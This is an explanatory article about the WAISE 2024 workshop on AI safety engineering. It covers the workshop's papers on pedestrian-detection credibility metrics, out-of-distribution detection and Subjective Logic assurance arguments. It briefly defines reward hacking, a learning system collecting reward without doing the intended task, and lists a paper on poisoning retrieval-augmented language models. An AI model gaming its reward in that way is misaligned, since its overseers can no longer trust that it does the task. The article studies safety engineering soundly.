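# WAISE 2024: the Seventh International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering

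## The workshop: purpose, organizers, programme and papers

WAISE 2024, the Seventh International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering, was a one-day meeting in Florence, Italy, on 17 September 2024. Most of its papers deal with how to build and test cars, trains, drones and other systems, and argue that they are safe, when some of their parts have learned their behaviour from data. The workshop was part of SAFECOMP, an annual conference on the safety, reliability and security of computer systems. A technical committee of the European Workshop on Industrial Computer Systems founded the conference in 1979 (ERCIM News, 2024). WAISE was one of four workshops announced for the day (SAFECOMP, 2024); the other three dealt with embedded systems, methods of assurance, and security as a route to safer architectures.

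In WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2024), the organizers invited people from AI, safety engineering, ethics, certification and robotics, and from industries as different as aerospace and retail. They hoped to make AI-based systems "more trustworthy, accountable and ethically aligned". The workshop's papers cover a narrower range and are mostly about engineering.

### Why learned components trouble safety engineering

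Safety engineering is the discipline of finding how a system could cause harm and reducing that risk to an accepted level. For a car's automatic emergency brake, an engineer asks what could go wrong, such as braking too late or on an empty motorway. The engineer then writes requirements, for instance that full braking must begin within a fixed time after the controller reports an obstacle. A programmer writes code to meet each requirement, and a tester writes tests for it. An assessor can then ask which requirement any piece of the code serves, and if a test fails, somebody can find the lines at fault.

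The system also needs a part that spots pedestrians. Nobody knows how to specify in pixel values what a person looks like from behind, in a raincoat, half hidden by a parked van. So developers collect thousands of street images, mark the pedestrians in them, and run a training program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until its output roughly agrees with the marks. This makes the detector a machine-learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from data rather than from rules somebody wrote. The requirement to find pedestrians still exists on paper, but engineers can't trace it through the training step to the detector's behaviour, because no line of code deals with raincoats. If the detector misses a person in one, they can add raincoat pictures and train again, which often helps but may also change the detector's answers on pictures it used to get right.

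The workshop's founders wrote in WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2018) that machine learning was replacing system modelling and programming as the way to adapt a machine to its surroundings, and that the statistical models it produces are opaque. They thought this opacity was especially hard to handle in machines that also act with little human control, such as autonomous vehicles and assistive robots.

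Researchers disagree about how much of traditional safety engineering still works for AI. Mario Trapp, a co-editor of the 2024 workshop volume, writes in the abstract of a lecture at McMaster University that complete specification and upfront guarantees are no longer enough for AI-based systems, and that engineers have to extend them. The organizers of a separate workshop, AISafety 2024, went further in their call on EasyChair, a site that handles conference submissions. They called the foundations of traditional safety engineering "inadequate" for AI that interacts with people and the physical world with increasing autonomy. Neither text offers data to support its position. The WAISE papers are mostly closer to Trapp's view, since they keep requirements, tests and arguments and try to fix them where they fail for machine learning.

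The repairs have a vocabulary of their own, and the pedestrian detector can carry all of it.

Safety assurance is the work of producing justified confidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For the detector, that use might be daytime driving in a city at up to 50 km/h. Engineers usually present the result as an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its safety claims in a stated setting. The main claim might be that the car will not hit a pedestrian it could have avoided. It rests on smaller claims that the camera works in rain, the detector misses few enough people, and the brake responds in time. Evidence such as test results and analyses supports these claims. The claim about the detector is the difficult one, because "few enough" needs a number, and that number comes from a set of test images that is only a sample of what the streets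 will contain.

A miss of this kind, where the system fails to report something that is there, is a false negative. Some misses are much more dangerous than others, but a plain count of missed pedestrians gives a distant miss the same weight as a fatal one. At 50 km/h, a car covers about 14 metres a second and needs roughly another 14 metres to brake hard to a stop on a dry road. If the camera delivers 30 pictures a second and the detector loses a pedestrian for one picture, the car moves about half a metre in that time. If the detector loses a pedestrian who is 25 metres ahead for a full second, the car can no longer stop in time.

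Inputs that resemble a network's training data are in-distribution, and those that don't are out-of-distribution (OOD). For a detector trained on pictures of summer streets, a July afternoon is in-distribution and a snowstorm is OOD. A person in a carnival costume may also be OOD, but exactly where the border runs is partly a matter of judgement. The network produces an answer in either case, and the answer may not show that the picture was unlike anything in the training set.

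This is why engineers add a runtime monitor, a separate check that flags a component's outputs during operation when the rest of the system should not trust them. A monitor for the detector might compare successive pictures and raise an alarm when a pedestrian disappears between them, so that the car slows down. Monitors also make mistakes, and constant false alarms make the car useless. A monitor that is itself machine-learned needs its own assurance case.

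### From the first edition to the seventh

The first WAISE met in Västerås, Sweden, on 18 September 2018. Its organizers were Huascar Espinoza of the French research institute CEA LIST, Orlando Avila-García (then at the technology company Atos), Rob Alexander of the University of York and Andreas Theodorou of the University of Bath. The steering committee included people who worried about advanced AI in general, such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Roman Yampolskiy of Louisville, as well as Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles. According to SAFECOMP's *Conference Program and Practical Information* (2018), Koopman gave the opening keynote, on technical and social issues in vehicle safety, and François Terrier gave an invited talk on qualifying safety-critical components that use machine learning. Each of the six paper sessions ended in a debate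 panel with appointed discussants.

The computer-science bibliography dblp lists seventeen papers for that year in *37th SAFECOMP Workshops 2018* (2018). Several dealt with uncertainty in automated driving and would have fitted in at Florence better than the rest. Verdiesen, Dignum and Rahwan wrote about design requirements for a "moral machine" for autonomous weapons, and Sarma, Hay and Safron about the neuropsychology of human values. Behzadan, Munir and Yampolskiy proposed a "psychopathological approach" to safety in AI and in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full breadth of human intellectual ability.

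The topics the organizers asked for covered the same range, and they changed over time. Some of the changes can be dated using the second call, from WAISE (2019).

| Topic in the call | 2018 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value alignment | yes | no | no |
| Goal alignment | yes | no | no |
| Weaponization of AI-based systems | yes | no | no |
| The trolley problem | yes | no | no |
| Avoiding negative side effects | yes | yes | no |
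| Reward hacking | yes | yes | yes |
| Scalable oversight | yes | no | yes |
| Safe exploration against exploitation | no | yes | yes |
| Formal methods | no | no | yes |
| Shared autonomy and human-autonomy teaming | no | no | yes |
| Generative AI in engineering safety-critical systems | no | no | yes |

Value alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act in accordance with human values, and goal alignment is the narrower problem of getting it to pursue the goal its designers intended. Both topics, along with weaponization, were off the list by the second year. They disappeared before generative AI was added, so the rise of language models does not explain their removal. The organizers gave no reason in their calls. The 2024 call, like the first, invited work beyond the listed topics, so researchers could still have submitted a paper on value alignment.

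The 2024 list of topics included reward hacking and scalable oversight, which AI alignment researchers also study. Reward hacking occurs when a system that learns from a reward signal finds a way to collect the reward without doing the intended task. Scalable oversight concerns how people can supervise systems whose outputs are too many or too difficult to check one by one. None of the eleven papers in Florence took either as its main subject. Researchers could submit work on AGI elsewhere in 2024, because the AISafety organizers explicitly asked on EasyChair for research that connects present-day safety problems with those of more capable systems.

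The second edition took place in Turku, Finland, on 10 September 2019, with thirteen papers, and its programme was already much more like that of 2024. In dblp's list for that year, *38th SAFECOMP Workshops 2019* (2019), one paper is about machine ethics, a critique of the Moral Machine (an online experiment that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare). The rest are about verification, uncertainty, standards, monitors and similar topics. Some authors worked on the same problem for years. Woehrle, Gladisch and Heinzemann set out open questions in testing learned vision functions for automated driving in 2019, and all three co-wrote a 2024 paper on measuring pedestrian detection. Krzysztof Czarnecki of the University of Waterloo had papers at the first, second and seventh workshops. The sixth edition accompanied SAFECOMP (2023), so the numbering fits one workshop a year.

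### Organizers, review and timetable in 2024

Five people organized the seventh edition, according to WAISE (2024): Simos Gerasimou (University of York, UK), Chih-Hong Cheng (Chalmers University of Technology, Sweden), Zakaria Chihani (CEA LIST, France), Orlando Avila-García (Arquimea Research Center, Spain) and Mauricio Castillo-Effen (Lockheed Martin, an American aerospace and defence company).

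Avila-García had helped to found the workshop, and Gerasimou and Chihani had organized the second edition.

Authors could submit four kinds of contribution: full scientific papers of up to 12 pages, short position papers of up to 6 pages, proposals of up to 2 pages for technical talks or sessions, and doctoral papers of 6 to 8 pages in which a PhD student, as sole author, described their dissertation research. These lengths included references. The 2018 and 2019 calls had no doctoral category. At least three programme committee members reviewed each paper. Review was single-blind, meaning that reviewers knew the authors' identities but authors did not know the reviewers'.

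Full papers were due on 5 May 2024. The organizers promised decisions by 31 May and wanted final versions by 10 June. Reviewers therefore had under four weeks, which is enough time to catch a muddled argument but hardly enough to rerun an experiment, and authors had ten days for corrections. Erwin Schoitsch, who chaired the SAFECOMP workshops in 2018 and co-edited the 2024 volume, wrote in the 2018 programme that the workshops used different selection criteria from the main conference because they encouraged work in progress and potentially controversial topics. The 2024 categories fit that description, which is a reason to be cautious about relying on any single result from the workshop.

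According to SAFECOMP's *Workshops Program* (2024), WAISE had four blocks totalling five and a half hours, from 9:00 to 10:00, 10:30 to 12:00, 13:30 to 15:30 and 16:00 to 17:00. The other workshops ran at the same time in other rooms. No reliable record of the 2024 keynote speakers or their talk titles has been found.

### The proceedings and the eleven papers

Springer published the papers of all four workshops together in *Computer Safety, Reliability, and Security. SAFECOMP 2024 Workshops* (Ceccarelli, Trapp and colleagues, 2024), volume 14989 of its series *Lecture Notes in Computer Science*. The editors report 36 papers from 64 submissions. Eleven of the papers come from WAISE, more than from any other workshop. The joint figures do not give WAISE's own acceptance rate, which could be anywhere from 28% (11 of 39), if all 28 rejected submissions had gone to WAISE, to 100%, if none had.

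The table follows the order of the volume as listed in dblp's *43rd SAFECOMP Workshops 2024* (2024). Ten of the papers concern a recognizable kind of system or component. The exception, *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence for Safety Engineering* (Carnevali and Lippi, 2024), looks at safety engineering in general. It considers combining neural networks, which cope with uncertainty and large volumes of data, with symbolic methods, in which people state knowledge, rules and constraints explicitly.

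| Authors | Paper | System studied | Type of contribution | Printed pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lyssenko, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues | *A Flow-Based Credibility Metric for Safety-Critical Pedestrian Detection* | Pedestrian detector in a car | Metric | 16 |
| Zoppi, KhoKhar, Ceccarelli and colleagues | *Bringing Classifiers into Critical Systems* | Classifiers (components that sort inputs into categories) in critical systems | Position paper | 7 |
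| Addad and Kapusta | *Homeopathic Poisoning of RAG Systems* | Language model that retrieves documents before it answers | Security attack | 7 |
| Orglmeister, Bochinski, Eiselein and colleagues | *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Image classifier | OOD detection method | 14 |
| Kirchheim and Ortmeier | *Language Models as Reasoners for Out-of-Distribution Detection* | Image classifier | OOD detection method | 12 |
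| Burton, Herd and Zacchi | *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements* | Machine-learned components with numerical safety targets | Evaluation method | 14 |
| Czarnecki | *Dual-Process System* | Autonomous robots | Architectural pattern | 7 |
| Ryan, von Essen, Shackley and colleagues | *Bridging the Reality Gap* | Learned flight controller of an inspection drone | Assurance of simulations | 13 |
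| Tóth, Bisztray and Erdodi | *LLMs in Web Development* | Website code in the language PHP, written by language models | Security evaluation | 13 |
| Carnevali and Lippi | *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence for Safety Engineering* | No single system | Conceptual paper | 8 |
| Zeller, Waschulzik, Cârlan and colleagues | *Continuous Development and Safety Assurance Pipeline for ML-Based Systems in the Railway Domain* | Machine-learned functions in trains | Development and assurance process | 14 |

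Four of the papers are 7 or 8 pages long and seven are 12 to 16, which probably corresponds to the short and full categories, although only Zoppi and colleagues put "position paper" in their title. The new topic in the call, generative AI as a tool for safety-critical engineering, drew less work than one might expect. Kirchheim and Ortmeier used a language model in a safety check, while the two security papers treat language models as a source of faults. The closest match to the topic appeared at SASSUR, the assurance workshop, where Clegg, Habli and McDermid used OpenAI's GPT-4 to generate failure logic, which describes how faults in the parts of a system lead to failures of the whole.

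After the 2024 workshop in Florence, the eighth WAISE took place in Stockholm on 9 September 2025, and SAFECOMP (2026) scheduled the ninth for 22 September 2026 in Valencia.

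## Detecting perception errors and unfamiliar inputs

Four of the WAISE papers address learned components that fail without any outward sign. For example, a pedestrian detector may stop detecting a person it had already detected, or a classifier may assign an unfamiliar kind of object to one of its existing classes.

### Pedestrians who vanish from the detector's output

*A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (Lyssenko, Gladisch and colleagues, 2024) proposes a metric, c-flow, that could expose missed pedestrians without human annotation. It uses optical flow, an estimate of how far each part of a picture has moved since the previous one. In one recording, the detector found a pedestrian about 2.5 seconds before a possible collision and lost the same person a quarter of a second later. The flow around the pedestrian jumped at about the same moment, which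 is the kind of change c-flow is meant to detect.

The calculation starts from the bounding box, the rectangle that a detector draws around a person. For each picture in a short window, Lyssenko and colleagues take the median horizontal flow inside the box. They then fit a straight line through these medians, on the assumption that the flow changes steadily when nothing odd happens. The gaps between the medians and the line are the residuals, and their sum, ε, measures how far the motion departs from a steady course. Because the flow also changes when the box grows, they compute Δd, the diagonal of the current box minus the diagonal of the previous one. They normalize both quantities and combine them:

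c-flow = sigmoid(Δd / ε), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A correct detection should score close to 1 and a miss close to 0.

As printed, the formula doesn't behave that way. A ratio of 2 gives a score of 0.88. If ε then grows twentyfold, the ratio falls to 0.1 and the score to 0.52, and no further increase in ε can push the score below 0.5. A score of 0.12 requires a ratio of −2, so either Δd or ε must be negative. Δd is negative when the box shrinks, but a larger ε then raises the score towards 0.5 instead of lowering it. The definition of ε is also a problem, because the residuals of an ordinary least-squares line with an intercept always sum to zero. Lyssenko and colleagues presumably summed absolute or squared values. The normalization probably resolves the remaining discrepancy, since subtracting an average, for instance,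 would make every below-average value negative. But the preprint does not specify the normalization, so readers cannot recompute the scores.

When the detector reports nothing, there is no box in which to measure the flow, so Lyssenko and colleagues extrapolate one. They draw a line through the upper left corners of the earlier boxes, move along it by the average step, and copy the width and height of the last detection. This requires at least two detections in the previous five pictures. Because the size is copied, the two boxes have equal diagonals if the last detection was in the previous picture. Δd is then zero and the formula gives exactly 0.5 before normalization, so here too, any low score has to come from the unspecified normalization step.

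They trained a common type of detector on one collection of street images and ran it on another, Argoverse. The detector was mediocre, which suited them because they wanted a variety of mistakes. Of the 142 pedestrian tracks they extracted, 17 were critical, meaning that the detector missed the pedestrian or placed the box badly with less than two seconds to a possible collision. Within those two seconds, a c-flow threshold of 0.1 flagged 88% of the misses and at most 1% of the correct detections. A threshold of 0.3 flagged every miss in the last second and 94% of those between one and two seconds, along with up to 2% of the correct detections. They inspected 35 correct detections with low scores and found 9 occluded pedestrians, 12 distant ones and 14 badly placed boxes, so some of these false alarms point to a real difficulty.

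Part of this separation may reflect the source of the boxes, though, because those for the misses came from human annotators and those for the correct detections came from the detector. Lyssenko and colleagues also tried the extrapolated boxes, which need no annotation of the missed pedestrian. The resulting scores correlated at 0.83 with the annotation-based ones and identified about 97% of the misses that those had. But this comparison contained only misses. A pedestrian can also walk out of the picture or behind a van, and Lyssenko and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for such cases. C-flow also cannot help with a pedestrian whom the detector never found.

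### Images unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution inputs, which do not resemble the training data, need a different check because there may be no earlier correct answer to compare with. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Orglmeister, Bochinski and colleagues, 2025) presents ProtoDistVAE, an image classifier with such a check built in. Most of the researchers work for a subsidiary of the German railway company Deutsche Bahn.

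The network's encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in space. A decoder then produces an approximation of the image from that point. In the same space, the network learns a prototype for each class, a sort of typical member, and classifies an image by the distance d from its point to each prototype. Each class receives the score −(d/α)^β, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Orglmeister and colleagues set α and β to 2. With these values, the pull towards a prototype is weak close by and grows with distance, so training keeps the images of a class in one region without squeezing them into a single point, from which the decoder could not redraw them individually.

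Suppose there are two classes, and an image lies at distances 1 and 3 from their prototypes. The scores are −0.25 and −2.25, and the nearer class gets a probability of 88%. A second image lies far from both prototypes, at distances 10 and 14. Its scores are −25 and −49, and the nearer class gets almost 100%. The probability is higher for the image that the network has less basis for classifying, because softmax depends only on the difference between the scores.

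In the paper's experiments, class probability worked better as a warning than the distance to the nearest prototype. The experiments also used a ratio of distances. The paper suggests that unfamiliar images may tend to land between the class regions, and a plot of one network's points shows this pattern. But the ratio also has a weakness, since distances of 10 and 30 give the same value as 1 and 3.

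The decoder has learned to reconstruct only familiar images, so it should reconstruct an unfamiliar one badly even if the image's point lies near a prototype. Orglmeister and colleagues measure the reconstruction error with LPIPS, a metric that approximates how different two images look to people. They rescale this error and the distance-based score, using familiar validation images as the reference, and combine the two in one of two ways. They either take the larger value, so that one high score is enough for a warning, or take the square root of the sum of the squares, so that two moderate scores can together trigger one.

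They compared the method with published results for earlier detectors. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher warning score than a randomly chosen familiar one. In the table, "near" means unfamiliar images that resemble the training data, and "far" means images that differ more.

| Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | ProtoDistVAE, AUROC | Best earlier method, AUROC |
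|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | near | 99.9% | 98.0% |
| MNIST | far | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs, 10 classes) | near | 80.0% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | far | 90.6% | 95.7% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 classes) | near | 65.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | far | 74.2% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet (larger, varied photographs) | near | 69.6% | 80.8% |
| ImageNet | far | 80.1% | 98.0% |

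In their abstract, Orglmeister and colleagues describe ProtoDistVAE as "outperforming previous methods". On this benchmark, that is true only for handwritten digits. On near-OOD CIFAR-100, the unfamiliar image gets a lower warning score than the familiar one in about one pair out of three. The network also classifies only 48.8% of the familiar CIFAR-100 images correctly, against 80.5% for an ensemble of ordinary networks, so a user who wanted the built-in check would have to accept a much worse classifier. Orglmeister and colleagues suggest that classification and OOD detection interfere with each other when they share one space. ProtoDistVAE did beat ProtoVAE, the design it extends, in almost all tests, so the claim is safer if limited to that comparison.

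The railway results are better. The team collected about 8,350 images each of people and trains from a camera on a commuter train, plus 5,001 image regions that an automatic detector had wrongly proposed as objects. ProtoDistVAE reached an AUROC of 88.8% with these false proposals as the unfamiliar inputs, and it distinguished people from trains about 99.5% of the time. It was one of the two best methods, along with PixMix, which mixes fractal patterns into the training images. The dataset is not public, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison. The team attributes the good result to uniform data, with the same camera angles and little variation in weather or light. A commuter line may well look like that for most of the year, but an operator would most want the check when conditions change, such as at the first snowfall.

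An engineer can also have the decoder draw the prototypes to see roughly what the network has learned before anybody relies on the classifier. On the railway data, the decoder often redrew background images as something like a person, and it associated stations and other regular structures with trains.

### Logical rules and language models

Most people would find a blue stop sign suspicious. Konstantin Kirchheim and Frank Ortmeier of the University of Magdeburg have written several papers on how to build such knowledge into an OOD detector. Their workshop paper, as its title indicates, uses a language model for the reasoning. Their related papers, published before and after it, use logical rules instead. The experiments in those related papers show the value of reasoning about an image's contents, but they don't test how well a language model does it.

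Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Logical Reasoning*, trained separate networks to recognize the type, colour and shape of German traffic signs. They wrote a rule for each of the 43 types, such as that a stop sign must be a red octagon. The rules allow 43 of the 1,720 possible combinations of type, colour and shape. The system rejects an image if the networks predict any other combination. Otherwise, it uses the networks' confidence to decide. The type network classified one unfamiliar image as a "priority road" sign with 100% confidence, while the other two predicted a red square. That sign should be yellow, so the system rejected the image and could give the colour as the reason.

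On traffic signs, the rules reduced false alarms from 0.99% to 0.60% of familiar images, with the detector set to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. On photographs of primates, the rules lowered AUROC from 95.9% to 92.2%. The species classifier was wrong on 18.6% of the familiar images, and a wrong species often broke a rule. The system had misclassified nearly half of the familiar images it rejected. An OOD benchmark counts these rejections as errors, although a safety engineer might want them.

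The strictness was the trouble, so Kirchheim and Ortmeier (2025), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks*, gave each rule a weight. A Markov logic network assigns every combination of concepts z the probability

P(z) = (1/Z) · exp(Σ wᵢφᵢ(z))

Here wᵢ is the weight of rule i, φᵢ(z) is 1 if z satisfies the rule and 0 if it doesn't, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weights are learned from familiar images. Only the ranking of images matters for detection, so the outlier score leaves out Z and the exponential and is simply −Σ wᵢφᵢ. Breaking the stop-sign rule, which has a weight of about 4.89, raises the score by that amount. The method then multiplies this score by the share of familiar images that a conventional detector rates as at least as unusual as the image being tested. The rule score is normally negative, so a small share moves the product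 up towards zero and marks the image as more suspicious.

The change made little difference on traffic signs, where AUROC was 99.80% with no rules, 99.85% with strict rules and 99.89% with weighted ones. Photographs of celebrities were a clearer test because almost every rule about faces has exceptions. Conventional detection with an ensemble of networks reached 83.4%. Adding strict rules lowered that to 54.5%, while adding weighted rules raised it to 90.4%.

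These gains depend on the concept networks making different mistakes. When Kirchheim and Ortmeier let the traffic-sign networks share most of their parameters, the score of the system with strict rules fell to 57.0%. With weighted rules the system scored 98.9%, slightly below the 99.1% that the same networks scored without rules. A car or train would therefore have to run a separate network for each concept to get these gains.

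For the faces, an algorithm chose five rules from 702 candidates. One is that everybody is young, and another is that anyone wearing heavy makeup has grey hair. The makeup rule makes sense only if its weight is negative, which the method allows, so that breaking the rule makes an image look more normal. An assessor who read the rules without their weights could therefore take a rule to mean the opposite of what it does. Kirchheim and Ortmeier warn that learned rules, such as one that people who are not male have no beard, could build discrimination into the detector.

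A language model could in principle supply this kind of knowledge without a search or a hand-written list, but it can also supply false knowledge. Before the workshop, Dai, Lang and colleagues had found in *Exploring Large Language Models for Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection* that indiscriminate use of language-model descriptions does "catastrophic damage" to detection, because some of those descriptions are made up.

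Many researchers now use vision-language models such as CLIP, which connect images with text. A developer can give such a model the names of the familiar classes and check whether an image fits any of them, without training on those classes. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, call the results remarkable but note that nobody fully understands why the approach works so well. This makes it harder to argue that a system using it is safe. Kim, Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Reflexive Guidance*, have the model generate concepts suited to each image and use them to improve its own detection.

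*Harnessing Large Language and Vision-Language Models for Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection* says earlier work with these models concentrated on far-OOD images, possibly at the expense of near-OOD ones, which resemble familiar images and are also the weak spot of ProtoDistVAE. Its method first uses a language model to name broader categories for the familiar classes and describe typical backgrounds. *Vision Also You Need* (2026) criticizes methods that use a language model to suggest likely outliers for relying too heavily on text and neglecting difficulties in the images themselves. Older tests may hide differences between methods. The abstract of *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes conventional benchmarks as saturated and introduces three harder ones. The traffic-sign scores above 99% are consistent with saturation.

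### What the system does with a doubtful answer

A warning score improves safety only if another part of the system reacts to it. In the title of their position paper, Zoppi, Khokhar, Ceccarelli and Bondavalli ask whether people who bring classifiers into critical systems are "barking up the wrong tree". In related publications, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues argue that classifiers will always make some mistakes, however hard developers work on accuracy, and that engineers should treat a classifier as a structural part of the system instead of testing it in isolation. Zoppi and Khokhar (2025), in *Bringing Machine Learning Classifiers Into Critical Cyber-Physical Systems*, add that a classifier should be able to reject uncertain predictions, so that the system receives no answer (an omission) instead of a wrong one. In *What is missing in mission-critical systems*, his notes on a talk by Bondavalli,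 António Casimiro records the same advice to build in mechanisms that control failures "rather than striving for perfect accuracy".

Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2025) tested nine designs of this kind on images and tabular data in *Fail‐Controlled Classifiers*, and found that the designs could reject most misclassifications. The best design depended on the surrounding system. One suited systems that can tolerate many omissions, and another gave the highest accuracy. The researchers think the surrounding system may handle rejections easily.

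ProtoDistVAE supports the argument about isolated testing. Its AUROC of 88.8% averages over all thresholds, but a train has to use a single threshold, and its designers need to know how many real people the classifier would reject at that threshold. Rejections can also be hard to handle. If the train ignores them, it will miss a person on the track whom the classifier rejects for looking unusual, but if it brakes for every one, it will stop for shadows and signal boxes.

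The two detectors also differ in how they can be used with existing systems. c-flow needs only the pictures and the boxes, so it would suit a detector whose inner workings are not accessible. *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box classifiers* (Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues, 2026) covers monitors for classifiers of this kind. ProtoDistVAE's check relies on its own prototypes and decoder, so an engineer can't add it to an existing classifier in the same way.

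Replacing errors with omissions raises a different problem with c-flow, because missing a pedestrian is already the dangerous failure. A classifier that rejects an image reports that it has no answer, but a detector that misses a pedestrian reports nothing, just as it would on an empty road, so the system first has to discover the omission. c-flow offers a way to do that for pedestrians it has seen before, but at the higher threshold it also flags up to 2% of correct detections. With 30 pictures a second and evenly spread errors, that would be a false alarm about every 1.7 seconds for each pedestrian at close range. Passengers might accept a car that eased off the accelerator each time, but not one that braked hard.

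## Safety arguments and system design for learned components

An engineer with a detector, a test score and perhaps a monitor still has to justify letting the car drive. In *Uncertainty-Aware Evaluation of Quantitative ML Safety Requirements*, Burton, Herd and Zacchi (2024) point out that it is often unclear how a metric relates to a safety requirement, what target value would show that the system meets the requirement, and how much confidence the measurement deserves. Their method expresses the properties of a learned function, and the evidence for them, as opinions in Subjective Logic and then combines the opinions.

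### How a test score becomes evidence

The calculus comes from Jøsang's *Subjective Logic* (2016). An opinion about a claim consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, which add up to 1, and a base rate a, the probability one would give the claim with no evidence at all. The projected probability P = b + a·u turns the opinion into a single number by counting a share of the uncertainty as belief. If a test produces r successes and s failures, then

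b = r / (r + s + W), d = s / (r + s + W), u = W / (r + s + W)

The prior weight W, usually 2, determines how quickly evidence reduces uncertainty. The counts below are invented for illustration, with W = 2, a = 0.5 and a 98% success rate in every row.

| Successes | Failures | b | d | u | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 1 | 0.942 | 0.019 | 0.038 | 0.962 |
| 98 | 2 | 0.961 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.971 |
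| 9,800 | 200 | 0.980 | 0.020 | 0.0002 | 0.980 |

An ordinary test report would show 98% in all three cases. The opinions also show how much testing each figure is based on, and each opinion corresponds to a Beta probability distribution, from which an engineer can read a range for the true success rate.

Burton and colleagues illustrate the method with a practical example and draw general conclusions about the confidence that such evidence can give. Two of them, Herd and Burton (2024), had already published a numerical example in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, which considers a highway pilot that must notice construction signs so that it can hand control back to the driver. They trained a network on German traffic signs and tested it on 480 images of construction signs. It recognized 470, a recall (the share of real signs it finds) of 98%. The opinion is b = 0.975, d = 0.021 and u = 0.004,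 and they report a 95% interval of 95.6% to 99.1% for the true recall. They advise safety engineers to use the lower end of that interval.

They then asked how far to trust the measurement. They used the network's Brier score, the average squared difference between its predicted probabilities and the actual outcomes, to form a second opinion, with a belief of 0.995 that the probabilities are sound. An operation called trust discounting multiplies the belief and disbelief in the first opinion by 0.995 and adds the remainder to the uncertainty, which rises from 0.004 to 0.01. A test on only 198 images would leave the same uncertainty, so half a percent of distrust has the same effect as discarding more than half of the evidence. The lower end of the interval drops to 94%.

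Some of the printed figures don't follow from the formulas. The second opinion should have an uncertainty of 0.004 instead of 0.0002, and the first interval should begin at about 96.2%. The final figure is still 94% after these corrections, although a blog post by Fraunhofer, the German research organization where both researchers worked, gives about 95%.

The meaning of the discount is less clear. A network can output poorly calibrated probabilities and still classify every sign correctly, and the 10 misses already include any harm from poor calibration on these images. Herd and Burton concede that the result expresses "subjective trust", and that researchers still have to check how well it captures the actual statistical uncertainty.

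The calculus also cannot correct for unrepresentative test data. If all 480 images show dry roads in daylight, the opinion is the same as for a varied set, and with 48,000 such images the uncertainty almost vanishes even though nobody has tested the network in snow. Herd and Burton try to account for this by discounting for coverage. They list combinations of conditions, such as night, fog and an icy road, and define coverage as the share of these that the test images contain. They assumed values for coverage instead of measuring it. At 99% coverage the lower end of the interval fell to 91%, and at 90% coverage to 70%. But somebody has to write the list, and the coverage score does not fall when a condition is missing because nobody thought of it. *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (2023) argues more generally that confidence figures are themselves uncertain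 and depend on subjective judgement, and recommends combining them with qualitative arguments.

One way to bring in such arguments is to write down specific reasons for doubt, known as defeaters, such as "the test set contains no snow". *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-Based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (2025) brings them into the calculus. Another is to separate the claim about the network from the assumptions behind it. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, a companion paper in the same volume, treat a safety argument as a contract: if certain assumptions hold, the function guarantees certain behaviour. For the highway pilot, one assumption is that the camera works within its specified range. The argument then needs an opinion on whether the assumptions hold, one on whether the function behaves safely when they do, and one on whether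 the system stays safe when they don't. In ordinary probabilities, the calculation is

P(safe) = P(A) · P(safe | A) + P(not A) · P(safe | not A)

where A stands for the assumptions. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that they hold 95% of the time, that the function is then safe in 98% of cases, and that the system copes with 60% of the rest. The total is 96.1%. Improving the network from 98% to 99% raises it to 97.1%, while improving the response to broken assumptions from 60% to 90% raises it to 97.6%. This is where an OOD detector such as ProtoDistVAE could enter an assurance case.

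### Where the target value comes from

An engineer still needs to know whether 94% is good enough. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) starts with a limit on how often an aircraft function may fail and derives a limit for the learned component. In its example, a system uses a camera on a taxiing aircraft to detect No Entry signs and warn the crew. The pilots are also looking out of the window, so losing the warning counts as a minor failure, which aviation guidance permits once in a thousand flight hours. An earlier safety analysis had allowed the learned component to miss signs on 4 in 10,000 flights. The example assumes an average of two signs per flight, so Pai halves this to 2 misses per 10,000 signs.

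At 30 knots, the aircraft covers 46 metres while the pilot reacts and another 20 metres while braking. The system must detect the sign from 85 metres away, which leaves about 19 metres, or 1.2 seconds, to confirm it. In that time the network produces 12 yes-or-no outputs, and a later processing step confirms the sign if enough of them are positive.

This illustration assumes that detecting the sign in six of the 12 pictures is enough. If misses were independent from one picture to the next, the network could miss the sign in about 12% of pictures and the component would still meet its target. If rain on the lens made the network miss the sign in either all 12 pictures or none, the highest allowable miss rate would be 0.02%. The same aircraft-level target therefore allows miss rates that differ by a factor of about 600, depending on whether misses come in runs. The detector that lost a pedestrian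 for several pictures in a row gives a reason to expect such runs.

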